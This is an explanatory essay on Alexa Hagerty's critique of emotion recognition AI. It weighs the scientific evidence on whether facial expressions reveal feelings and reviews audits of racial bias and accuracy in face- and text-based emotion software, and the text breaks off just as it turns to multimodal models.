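# Alexa Hagerty's critique of emotion recognition AI

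## What Hagerty argues and where the argument comes from

Emotion recognition technology (ERT) is software that assigns an emotion to a person based on their face, voice, text or other signals. Companies use it to test how customers react to products, and it is also used in hiring, policing and schools. Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist, has argued since 2021 that the software rests on disputed science, that it is racially biased, and that it would be dangerous even if it worked. She writes mainly about systems that analyze faces.

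Hagerty earned her doctorate at Stanford and was a research associate at the University of Cambridge when she began to write about ERT. Most of her research concerns human rights. Her biography on the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Alexa Hagerty* page lists work on forensic and biometric technologies, including their use to identify the dead after political violence in Latin America and in the war in Ukraine. So she approaches ERT as someone who studies how institutions use technology. Her case against it relies entirely on other researchers for experiments on faces and tests of commercial software.

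### How software reads a face

A typical system works in three steps. First, it finds a face in a photograph or video frame and crops the picture to it. It then measures the face, either by tracking points around the brows, eyes and mouth or by passing the pixels through a neural network that has learned which patterns matter. Some systems convert these measurements into action units, the numbered muscle movements in the Facial Action Coding System, such as raising the cheek or pulling up the lip corner. Finally, the system scores each emotion on a fixed list and labels the face with the highest-scoring one, such as "happy" or "angry".

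Developers train the software to link facial movements to emotion labels by collecting many pictures, each with an emotion word attached, and adjusting the software until its labels match. The result therefore depends heavily on who attached the words and what they knew. For *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark made of computer-generated faces, labellers moved a slider from 0 to 7 to record how strongly a face seemed to show an emotion. They were told to go with first impressions and not to worry too much about being right. Nobody could have checked their answers against the feelings of the people pictured, because the faces didn't belong to real people.

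Real photographs pose the same difficulty, since a labeller who sees only a picture is also guessing. *Interpretable Explainability in Facial Emotion Recognition and Gamification for Data Collection* (2022), which describes a game called Facegame that collects players' facial expressions, asked whether the players' data represented emotional expressions accurately, but this leaves open what the players felt. When a vendor says a system is 90 per cent accurate on labelled pictures, the figure usually measures agreement with the labellers. The Institute for the Future of Work's central complaint in *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) is that the systems pick up surface cues, such as a furrowed brow, and label them as evidence of an inner state.

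### Two theories of emotion

How much this matters depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings, and psychologists disagree about that. Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s, holds that a few emotions are innate and that each has a characteristic facial expression shared by all people. The usual list is happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Ekman allowed that people hide and fake expressions, and that cultures teach different "display rules" about when to do so.

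The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies this. Her theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain makes an emotion in context, out of bodily sensation, past experience and learned concepts. On this theory, anger is a category of varied episodes in which people may scowl, cry or smile coldly at a rival, with no single movement common to all of them. Ekman's theory implies that good enough software could pick out a signal of emotion in a face, while Barrett's implies that software with only a face to go on lacks most of the information it would need.

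### The April 2021 article

Hagerty made her case most fully in an article with Alexandra Albert, who studies citizen science at University College London (UCL). The Conversation, a website on which academics write for general readers, published it in April 2021, and The Next Web and the Independent reprinted it within the month. Hagerty and Albert (2021), in *Feeling uneasy*, as the Independent titled it, begin with a job interview in which software scores the candidate's face for nervousness, empathy and dependability. Set out as premises, with the conclusion last, their argument runs:

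1. Most ERT assumes basic emotion theory: emotions are biologically built in, and people everywhere express them in the same way.
2. Researchers dispute that assumption. Anthropologists find that people in different societies express emotions differently, and a 2019 review for the Association for Psychological Science found no scientific support for reading emotional states off facial movements in the way people commonly suppose.
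3. The systems are racially biased. In one study they scored Black people's faces as angrier than white people's, whatever the expression.
4. Accurate systems could still harm people, because institutions that already discriminate could turn them against the communities they mistreat.
5. So the public must deliberate on how, and whether, anyone should use ERT.

The word "most" in the first premise matters because a developer can give up the assumption that expressions are universal and still build a system that reads emotions from faces. The instructions for *EmoNet-Face*, for instance, concede that culture and society always influence emotion recognition and that it is never fully objective, yet the project's stated purpose is to help AI assistants respond to their users' feelings. Evidence of cultural variation is a weak objection to a developer who already accepts it. The stronger objection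 doubts that a feeling can be inferred from a facial movement even within a single culture, and Hagerty and Albert rely on the 2019 review to support it.

For the third premise, they acknowledge that there is little research on racial bias in ERT, and they rely on the much larger record of bias in facial recognition, the technology that identifies who a person is. The inference is reasonable because the two technologies share cameras, training methods and sometimes vendors. But they perform different tasks, and only tests of emotion software can settle whether the same bias appears there.

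For the fourth premise they turn to Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who had told MIT Technology Review that facial recognition can hurt people in two ways. It can fail, with higher error rates for people of colour, which puts them at greater risk, or it can work, and someone can use it as a weapon to harass a community. Raji has pursued both concerns. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition needs auditing and ethics standards to be safe* reports her view that weaponisation has become more pressing as some systems have nearly closed their accuracy gaps between groups. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), she and her co-authors complain that researchers have done little to set out systematically how AI products fail.

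The danger of accurate systems does not depend on the first three premises. Even if the science were sound and engineers removed all racial bias, so that the software named each person's feeling correctly, a police force could still use it to pick out the frightened people at a protest. An employer could still use it to learn which staff resent a new manager, and would do so more effectively than with faulty software. Hagerty and Albert ask: if ERT could read everyone's feelings accurately, "do we want such intimate surveillance in our lives?" Better accuracy figures from a vendor, or research vindicating Ekman, would therefore leave part of the critique unanswered.

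This independence has drawbacks, though. Raji was speaking of software that identifies people, whose answers can be checked against a passport. A perfect reader of emotions is far more hypothetical, and if the 2019 review is correct, it may be impossible to build one that works from faces alone. The same machine cannot both fail because faces do not reveal feelings and threaten us because it reads them perfectly. The worry about accuracy makes most sense as a warning about future systems that have more than a face to work from. A milder version applies today, since people may reasonably object to a camera that watches them for signs of feeling whether or not it guesses right. Either way, the premise also assumes that the institutions in question are unjust and that feelings deserve privacy.

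Some developers propose ERT as an aid for autistic people in social situations, and Hagerty does not deny that such tools might help. But she told Tech Monitor that where the public has no say over a technology, its good applications "essentially get used as an excuse for wider implementation". This is a political prediction, and she offers no case in which it has happened with ERT. It explains why public deliberation is so important to her conclusion, since in her view whether a tool is acceptable or alarming depends on who decides on its use.

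The fourth premise best supports the call for deliberation, because whether a society wants machines that detect feelings is a question of values, on which citizens have as much standing as engineers. The second premise supports it less. If the software cannot do what its sellers promise, that is a matter for scientific review and consumer protection rather than a public vote. Later in 2021, Hagerty went beyond deliberation and called for regulation and for bans on some uses, possibly all.

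Hagerty and Albert do not name Ekman or Barrett. They refer to "basic emotions" and credit the 2019 review to the association that published it, although Barrett led it, as McGill University notes in its introduction to ERT. Their argument also does not depend on Barrett's theory that brains construct emotions from concepts. Their second premise requires only that expressions vary too much to support inferring feelings from faces, which someone could accept while rejecting her theory.

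Ekman's name appears in *We Cannot Begin to Talk About Benefits*, a Goethe-Institut interview that Hagerty gave ahead of a festival in Dresden in November 2021. In it she calls the theory "simplistic" and says that researchers have increasingly challenged it, "if not outright debunked" it. The passage matches, almost word for word, one in an October report by the British innovation foundation Nesta, so it may be the project's standard description rather than an answer she composed for the interview. Its wording is also stronger than that of the April article, in which she and Albert called the science "controversial".

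### The 2019 review of AI around the world

Much of this reasoning predates Hagerty's interest in faces. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) reviewed social science research on AI and similar technologies in five regions. Igor Rubinov, also an anthropologist, worked with Hagerty at Dovetail Labs, a technology ethics consultancy. Over nine weeks, their team went through more than 800 journal articles and monographs in over a dozen languages. Microsoft paid for the work. Hagerty later listed Microsoft among the companies selling software they say can identify universal expressions.

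The review treats AI as a "technosocial system", by which Hagerty and Rubinov mean that its technical and social parts are inseparable. People's values shape what they build, which data they count and what they do with the result. A system can therefore cause harm while working exactly as its makers intended. Their example comes from Saudi Arabia, where women needed a male guardian's signed consent to travel abroad. The government replaced the paper slip with a mobile app, which sent guardians text messages about women's movements. Hagerty and Rubinov judge that the technology "was not necessarily biased or flawed". The harm came from the guardianship law, which the app made easier to enforce. Some women also used technology to fight back. The activist Manal al-Sharif told her Twitter followers whenever her husband received a text about her.

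This is the fourth premise of the 2021 article, made two years earlier and without reference to Raji. The wording is also similar. In 2019 Hagerty and Rubinov wrote of well-designed technologies that lead to injustice because people use them in a real world with "all its imperfections and problems", and in 2021 Hagerty and Albert warned of technologies that "work perfectly in an imperfect world". The Saudi case arguably supports the idea better, since it actually happened, whereas the perfect emotion reader does not exist.

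Hagerty and Rubinov also warn against treating a culture as a fixed list of traits, which the anthropologist and physician Arthur Kleinman calls the "trait list approach". They describe a doctor in California whose patient, a Mexican immigrant with HIV, kept failing to bring his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The doctor asked a medical anthropologist which cultural beliefs explained this. The anthropologist found that the father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

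The warning applies to ERT in a way that Hagerty and Albert don't state. If people in different societies express emotions differently, an engineer might propose one model for Japanese faces and another for Brazilian ones. That would replace a single universal list of expressions with a list for each nation. Such lists would miss what the bus driver's case shows, which is that people within a culture differ and that their circumstances often explain more than their nationality does. The same caution applies to the article's sentence about emotions differing "across cultures and societies", which a hasty reader could take as support for national models.

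The review offers little evidence about ERT. Hagerty and Rubinov found so little research on the social effects of AI that they reasoned from related technologies, such as mobile phones, social media and closed-circuit cameras. Emotion recognition appears twice, in a list of examples: an Indian start-up that gauged pupils' comprehension from their expressions, and a system in the São Paulo subway that recorded passengers' emotional responses to advertisements. Hagerty and Rubinov ask what such projects will lead to but do not answer. Hagerty carried over into 2021 a way of asking about technology and the conviction that ethical principles count for little until someone looks at what happens in practice.

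### Emojify

Hagerty's most public effort was Emojify, a website that opened in April 2021 and let visitors try emotion recognition on their own faces. Rubinov directed the design, and the team said the site did not collect or save images. It offered two short games.

In Fake Smile the player acts out happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger for a webcam while the software tries to name each one. The software can name every expression correctly and still be wrong about what the player feels. Hagerty told an interviewer, in a piece carried by The Verge Today, that "you didn't inwardly feel six different things, one after the other". In LBC's *Scientists create online game to show risks of AI emotion recognition* (2021), she said more broadly that the science assumes faces "perfectly mirror our inner feelings", and that anyone who has faked a smile knows better. This is a sound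 criticism of software that labels every smile "happy", but it is unfair as a description of basic emotion theory, since Ekman made room for faked expressions.

The game Fake Smile proves that error is possible but cannot show how common it is, which an employer or a court would need to know. That depends on reliability, which is how often an expression appears when the emotion is present, and specificity, which is how far the expression is confined to that emotion. Suppose, for illustration, that people are happy half the time and smile in 60 per cent of their happy moments. If they also smile in 10 per cent of their other moments, a smile indicates happiness about 86 per cent of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.35). If they smile in 40 per cent of their other moments, the figure falls to 60 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.50), not much better than a coin toss. Fake Smile is compatible with both cases. Its players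 also pose on request and are trying to fool the machine, so their success is weak evidence about faces that people make without thinking.

In Wink/Blink, the player sees a picture of someone with an eye closed, reads a paragraph about the situation, and decides whether the person is winking or blinking. The pairing has a history in anthropology. Clifford Geertz, borrowing from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, used the difference between a wink and a twitch to argue that a record of movement alone leaves out what the movement means. At the end, players learn that ERT is ordinarily used without any such description of the situation.

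That is a fair point about the systems of 2021, but the game doesn't fairly compare people with machines, because only the people get the text. A fair comparison would give the paragraph to both or to neither. The game shows a limit in what the software receives, which developers can change. Current AI models process pictures and text together, so developers could include the paragraph too. The objection still applies where a camera supplies only a face, as at an airport gate, and even a system with more context would still have to infer the feeling from it.

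When Nesta announced its grant to Dovetail Labs, the plan was to hold "citizen science labs" and test whether taking part changed people's views of emotion recognition and the research behind it. By the time Nesta's report *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0* came out in October 2021, the question had become whether games could engage the public in the debate. The report is positive about this. It cites 15,207 unique visits to the site in four weeks, more than 40,000 in all, and participation well above what the team had expected.

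Nesta reports much less about participants' opinions. Most of those who gave feedback "remained sceptical" of ERT "as a result of taking part", which leaves unclear whether the games made them sceptical or they already were. They worried mainly that the technology is inaccurate and oversimplifies human emotion, which are also the two themes of the games. Nesta doesn't give the number of responses or compare views before and after, and people who seek out a website critical of a technology are a poor sample of the public. According to LBC, the researchers said at the launch that visitors' answers to the optional questions would go into an academic paper, but no such paper seems to have appeared.

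## What studies of faces show about feelings

The scientific part of Hagerty and Albert's argument rests on one long review. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) asked whether anyone can justifiably infer a person's emotion from facial movements. Barrett's four co-authors worked in psychology, neuroscience, computer science and engineering, and two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had earlier published experiments that assumed such inferences were justified. The review covers the six most studied emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and draws on studies of adults, infants, people born blind and people in remote societies. It challenges the popular belief that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness reliably enough to act on, but it does not judge Ekman's theory as a whole.

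Software that labels a face has to infer the emotion that caused a facial movement. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference and write it as p(anger | scowl), the probability that someone is angry given that they are scowling. Most experiments measure reliability instead, which is p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls. Inferring anger from a scowl also requires specificity, meaning that people rarely scowl when they are not angry. The review also requires that the pattern hold across situations and cultures, and that there be good grounds for thinking the emotion was present.

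The review judges reliability on a scale adapted from one that Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner proposed in 1999. It counts a match at least 70 per cent of the time as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. These cut-offs are conventions from studies in which observers name the emotion in a photograph. But they are hard to dismiss as biased against basic emotion theory, since Keltner is one of its leading defenders.

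### How often the expected face appears

The review's main figures come from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by two Spanish psychologists. It covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. In most of the studies, researchers showed participants something meant to arouse an emotion, such as a film clip, and recorded their faces. On average, people made the expected face in 19 per cent of emotional episodes, just below the threshold for weak evidence. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was .32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) cites an enlarged version of the meta-analysis, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people and found similar averages of 22 per cent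 and .31.

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the complete predicted expression accompanied an emotion only 13 per cent of the time. Counting partial expressions as well raised the figure to 23 per cent.

Results from outside the laboratory are similar. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 produced a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which psychologists have often treated as the mark of real happiness. All 8 were interacting with other people when they smiled. In a second group, 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile.

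Hagerty and Albert wrote that there is "no scientific support" for the common assumption that observers can readily infer emotions from faces. This is a fair summary of the review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, but it would be too strong without the word "readily". In the review's abstract, Barrett and her co-authors write that people do smile when happy and scowl when angry "more than what would be expected by chance". They accept that a face gives some evidence of emotion, but not that it can be used to test for one.

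### Why a real link can still mislead

Some psychologists think faces are a much better clue than that. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on the Spanish meta-analysis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 50 per cent larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies comparing the same person's responses across occasions, and excluded studies of amusement from their main results for happiness. It argues that including these studies would have made the effects larger.

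The two sides are partly answering different questions. For a theorist who wants to know whether emotions and expressions are linked at all, a correlation of .30 is good evidence that they are. Someone judging a single face needs to know how often the judgment will be wrong, which depends on both the correlation and how common the emotion is.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person is angry 5 per cent of the time, scowls in 22 per cent of angry moments and scowls in 10 per cent of all other moments. A thousand moments would then divide like this:

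| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

About 10 per cent of scowls (11 of 106) come from someone who is angry. A scowl is evidence of anger, since it doubles the chance from 5 per cent to 10, and a researcher with enough observations would detect the link. But software that labelled every scowl "angry" would be wrong nine times out of ten and would miss the 39 of 50 angry moments without a scowl.

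If reliability rose from 22 to 70 per cent, the threshold for strong evidence, a scowl would still indicate anger only 27 per cent of the time. If reliability stayed at 22 per cent but people scowled in just 1 per cent of the moments when they were not angry, the figure would be 54 per cent. How often people scowl when they are not angry therefore matters more than reliability, but most studies do not report it. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues could give no overall estimate of specificity, and neither critics nor vendors can use these studies to calculate how often a scowl means anger.

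Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate reliability and specificity. They used 604 photographs of professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given each actor a scene to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Three trained coders recorded the action units in the faces, and 839 volunteers rated the written scenes for 13 emotions without seeing the pictures. The team then calculated how much each face overlapped with the one that basic emotion theory predicts for its scene.

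Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate levels of both reliability and specificity, and no emotion reached a strong level of either. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of their anger poses, and half of all scowls belonged to scenes that evoked something else. In an office, the share of scowls that express anger would probably be smaller still, because anger scenes made up about a fifth of the study's total (128 of 604) and anger is presumably rarer at work. Barrett applied this to ERT in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, saying that companies that claim to detect anger have software that can "probably detect scowling".

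The photographs are limited evidence, though. The actors were performing, and nobody recorded what they felt. Still pictures don't capture movement, so the coders could not score the head and eye movements in the predicted displays of pride and shame. Schatz was also making art books and may have preferred surprising faces to obvious ones. The study is better evidence of how skilled people depict emotions than of how felt emotions appear on the face. The same limitation applies when basic emotion theorists rely on posed pictures or developers train software on them.

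### The case for universal expressions

Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, whom he visited in the 1960s. He read them brief stories, one about the death of a child, and asked each listener to show how his face would look in that situation. He then played videotapes of nine Fore to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73 per cent of the happy faces, 68 per cent of the sad, 51 per cent of the angry, 46 per cent of the disgusted, 27 per cent of the surprised and 18 per cent of the fearful. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

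For four emotions, people with very different lives shared an idea of what the face should look like, which would be odd if expressions were just local custom. But the experiment compared poses with observers' labels and did not measure what anyone felt. Observers may also have agreed partly because they chose from a list of words. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in an article on her website that this kind of evidence disappears when researchers remove the list. Ekman also photographed the Fore in daily life and labeled the emotion in each picture based on what he knew of the situation. When later researchers showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, their answers matched his labels no more often than chance, with or without a list.

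Basic emotion theory has changed since then. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and his colleague Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They now also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch, and in how an expression unfolds over time. Ekman's side also complains that critics attack a cruder theory than anyone holds. Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions, according to a reply to Barrett on the Paul Ekman Group website.

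The revised theory is harder to refute and less useful to anyone selling software that reads only faces. Some of its support again comes from posed expressions. Cordaro, Keltner and others asked students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to act out 22 emotions, and found common poses, clearest for anger, fear and surprise. Barrett and colleagues compared such poses with spontaneous expressions and found that the poses fit the predicted expressions much better. People asked to pose anger show what they believe they do when angry, which may differ from what they actually do.

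Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, studied behaviour outside the laboratory. English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 short YouTube clips with words such as "awe" and "triumph", and the researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the labels. They ran it on six million videos from 144 countries and used separate software to identify what was happening in each one. Similar expressions appeared in similar situations across 12 world regions. For example, faces labelled "amusement" were associated with practical jokes, and those labelled "pain" with weightlifting.

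This is the best evidence that expressions follow a worldwide pattern, and it does not depend on posed expressions. But it links observers' labels to social contexts. Alan Cowen said in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". Barrett called the use of video and context a step forward, but she warned that the network might have absorbed the beliefs of its raters, who all came from one region and had to choose from a list of emotion words. A later project by Cowen, Keltner and others used a broader sample but has the same limit. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate what each one conveyed. They found 28 dimensions of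 meaning that people attribute to faces.

In the most recent survey, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and also concluded that the production of expressions is largely universal, with cultural nuances that differ between posed and spontaneous faces. This makes Hagerty and Albert's claim that emotions vary across societies look weaker, but their objection to the software still holds. If people everywhere scowled in 22 per cent of their angry moments, scowling would be universal but still a poor guide to anger.

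One experiment in that survey shows how both can hold. Japanese and American students watched stressful films and made broadly similar faces. When a high-status experimenter sat in the room, the Japanese students hid their feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. Ekman's theory attributes this difference to display rules. That reconciles the theory with the result, but it doesn't help a camera detect what a candidate feels in a job interview, where a high-status observer is always present and the candidate has good reason to smile.

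### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

The defenders' most relevant study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did ask people how they felt. The team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of things such as births, accidents, pets and practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotion words and rated the strength of each feeling. The team then tested how well the faces predicted the feelings a video aroused.

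Averaged across viewers, facial expressions predicted average reported experience very well, with correlations of .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan after a correction for sampling error. Averaging helps because one person's blank stare and another's habitual grin cancel out. With a recording of only one viewer, the correlation fell to .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. These lower figures measure how well one viewer's face predicts what the average viewer felt, not what that viewer felt.

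These numbers support one use of ERT more than another, though Hagerty tends to treat the two together. A film studio could learn something about whether a scene amuses audiences from a few hundred faces, but an employer judging whether one candidate is nervous has only the weak relationship found for individuals. Even the stronger result may overstate the relationship, because the instructions told viewers to use their faces expressively, after some people in pilot versions reported suppressing their reactions. The Japanese figures come from only 61 people. Cowen worked for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software and had no interest in finding weak results for individuals.

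Context changes the emotion that observers see in a face. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, pooled experiments in which people judged a face alone, a body or scene alone, and the two together. Agreement with the expected label rose by about 13 percentage points on average when face and context suggested the same emotion, and fell by 29 points when they clashed, as with a happy face on a cowering body.

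Adding a face changed judgments of the surroundings by 31 points, while adding surroundings changed judgments of the face by 14. The difference was not statistically significant once Steward and colleagues allowed for how clearly each picture signalled its emotion. This weakens the idea that faces have special authority, but it does not establish that faces and surroundings matter equally. The team also found signs that journals had favoured larger effects. The results support the point of Hagerty's Wink/Blink game about how people interpret faces, but they do not show that context makes anyone more accurate about feelings, because the "expected label" is itself a judgment by other observers. Software that analysed the whole scene might agree with human onlookers more often and share their mistakes.

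### The missing measure of emotion

To test whether faces reveal emotions, a researcher needs some other way of knowing which emotion is present, and nobody has an objective one. Barrett and colleagues report that hundreds of experiments have failed to find a pattern of heart rate, breathing or sweating that identifies a particular emotion. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. The patterns in brain scans that distinguish emotions in one study do not reappear in the next. Researchers therefore rely on judgment. They ask participants or onlookers which emotion is present, or decide for themselves which emotion a stimulus causes, such as fear in response to a snake.

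In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the scowls that followed as anger. The babies may well have been angry, but they may also have been confused or generally upset, and the scowls were the only evidence of anger in particular. Joseph Campos, one of the researchers, and his team later concluded that such faces go with distress in general.

Adults can report their feelings, though they may lack the words for an emotion or fail to notice it. This imprecision weakens the critics' case as well as the defenders', because it makes any correlation look smaller than it is. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' consistency scores. With hypothetical scores of .6 for self-reports and .8 for facial coding, an observed correlation of .30 would imply a true one of about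 .43. Faces may therefore be more closely tied to feelings than the meta-analyses suggest, although even .43 would leave most of the variation in feeling unexplained.

Training software on self-reports instead of onlookers' labels would not solve the problem, because the software could at best predict what people would say they feel.

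## What tests of the software show about bias and accuracy

A researcher can audit software for racial bias without knowing what anyone feels, by running comparable pictures of different groups through it and comparing the scores. Hagerty and Albert claim that ERT scores Black people's faces as angrier than white people's, whatever the expression. They base this on an audit by Lauren Rhue, who studies information systems.

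### The basketball portraits

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. She explained in The Conversation that she chose players because they are similar in age, athleticism and clothing, and because they look at the camera in their official pictures. Across 400 portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average. Microsoft's service scored Black players as three times as contemptuous.

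Those averages might only reflect who was smiling, so Rhue also compared players whose smiles were alike. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, 48.1. It rated Collison 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry. Software that reported only the top emotion would have labelled both men happy, but the difference in anger scores would matter to a security company that scans a crowd for high ones.

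When Rhue matched players by smile, Face++ still scored Black players as angrier at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous rather than angrier, mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as smiles widened. Hagerty and Albert's summary therefore fits Face++ but not Microsoft. Rhue was just as imprecise in an article for general readers, writing that both programs gave Black players more negative scores "no matter how much they smiled".

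The portraits can't show what the players felt, but Black players had no obvious reason to be angrier than white players when posing with the same smile for the same kind of picture. A bigger problem is that the study covers only men, two racial groups and one style of photograph, and in the Collison example the smile scores came from the software under audit. The study is also old. Microsoft decided in June 2022 to stop using the emotion features of its facial recognition software, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022). Rhue's results are good evidence about two products in 2018 and a reason to repeat the test on later systems.

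### Later audits of faces

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran a broader test of two high-scoring research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, both collections of labelled faces. They ran the models on FairFace, a set of 108,000 photographs sorted into seven groups by "observed race", the group that annotators assigned from the picture, which may differ from how the person identifies. For each combination of observed race and predicted emotion, they drew up to 50 pictures per model, 2,650 in all, and noted whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face.

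Among people the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4 per cent of those seen as White were smiling, compared with 33 per cent of those seen as Black and 37.7 per cent of those seen as Southeast Asian. The gaps for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant. The gap between White and Black faces was wider for neutral expressions, which made up 32.7 per cent of the negative labels for White faces and 51.2 per cent for Black faces. In total, about 84 per cent of the Black faces with a negative label were smiling or neutral, compared with 56 per cent of the White faces.

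These percentages give the share of negative labels that went to smiling people. They don't show how likely a smiling person was to get a negative label. Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce equal shares for every group, but that is true only if the groups smile equally often in the photographs. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5 per cent of smiling faces and 50 per cent of all others, regardless of race. If 80 per cent of one group's pictures show smiles, 29 per cent of its negative labels will go to smiling faces. If 85 per cent of another group's pictures show smiles, the figure is 36 per cent. Different rates of smiling could therefore produce a gap of the size Khan and Stinson found, though nothing in the audit suggests that this happened.

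Other studies also find racial differences, though not always between the same groups. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (2023) reports that two Western-built systems, one commercial and one open-source, were more accurate on Western faces than on Eastern ones. In *Faces of Fairness* (2025), Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor examined four common training sets and found significant demographic bias in all of them, most notably by race. Of the seven models they compared, those built on the transformer, the newer design behind today's language models, showed the most bias, though they were often at least as accurate as the others.

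*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) provides the clearest contrary result. It tested five open models, all trained on AffectNet, on 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight. The models labelled 60 per cent of Black children's expressions correctly and 61 per cent of White children's, a difference well within chance. Accuracy was lower for South Asian children, at 53 per cent, but there were only ten of them. An open mouth affected accuracy far more than race did. Accuracy was 46 per cent with the mouth open and 69 per cent with it closed, because the models tended to mistake an open mouth for surprise.

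This counts against any claim that ERT always works worse on Black faces. It doesn't settle whether the bias Rhue found persists, because two groups can have the same number of errors while one group's faces are more often misread as angry. Hagerty and Albert's third premise is best supported as a claim about risk. Racial bias has turned up often enough that a buyer should demand an audit of the particular product, with the errors broken down by emotion.

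### The same bias in text

Emotion software that analyses text instead of faces can also be biased. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion models on tweets from Los Angeles, some in General American English and some rich in features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They measured each model's false anger rate, which is how often it detected anger in tweets that annotators thought contained none. For SpanEmo, a popular model, the rate was 25 per cent on tweets in General American English and 60 per cent on tweets rich in features of the dialect.

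OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made such mistakes less often, at an average rate of about 12 per cent, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high on the dialect. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect. On anger, joy and disgust, the stronger models agreed more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did. Profanity affected the models and the non-speakers more than it affected the speakers.

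The standard of correctness here rests on the judgments of only three African American speakers of the dialect. They labelled the 406 dialect-heavy tweets, and a single person labelled about a quarter of them. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets. Still, a jump from 25 to 60 per cent is large, and it matters for face-reading software because developers like the idea of combining what a person says with what the face shows. Adding speech would give the software more information, but it could also introduce a bias against the way some people speak.

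### Accuracy outside the laboratory

A system can treat every group alike and still be inaccurate for all of them. Developers usually report accuracy on collections such as AffectNet and RAF-DB, which contain pictures from the internet that are supposed to show natural expressions. Khan and Stinson checked whether the expressions were posed in 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB. Because happy faces dominate both collections, the researchers drew equal numbers of images for each emotion label. They judged 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

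They had no established method for telling posed faces from spontaneous ones. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks did not rise, and other expressions as posed if they recognised an actor or saw a plain studio background or someone staring into the lens under bright artificial light. These rules may have counted some felt expressions as posed and missed some people who raised their cheeks for the photographer. The percentages also don't describe the full collections, because the sampling was balanced. But even a rough figure of 40 per cent gives reason to doubt that a good score on these pictures predicts performance on people who are not posing.

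Hallmen and colleagues found that five models were much less accurate on children's spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. The models correctly labelled between 66 and 96 per cent of posed studio portraits and between 49 and 64 per cent of a more varied set. On videos of children reacting spontaneously, they scored between 30 and 42 per cent, while answering "happy" every time would have scored 34. The models analysed single frames, which makes it harder to classify the expressions of children who are moving and talking.

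### Models that receive the context

The objection behind Hagerty's Wink/Blink game might not apply to multimodal models, which process pictures, sound and text together. Researchers have begun to measure whether information beyond the face helps these models recognize emotions.

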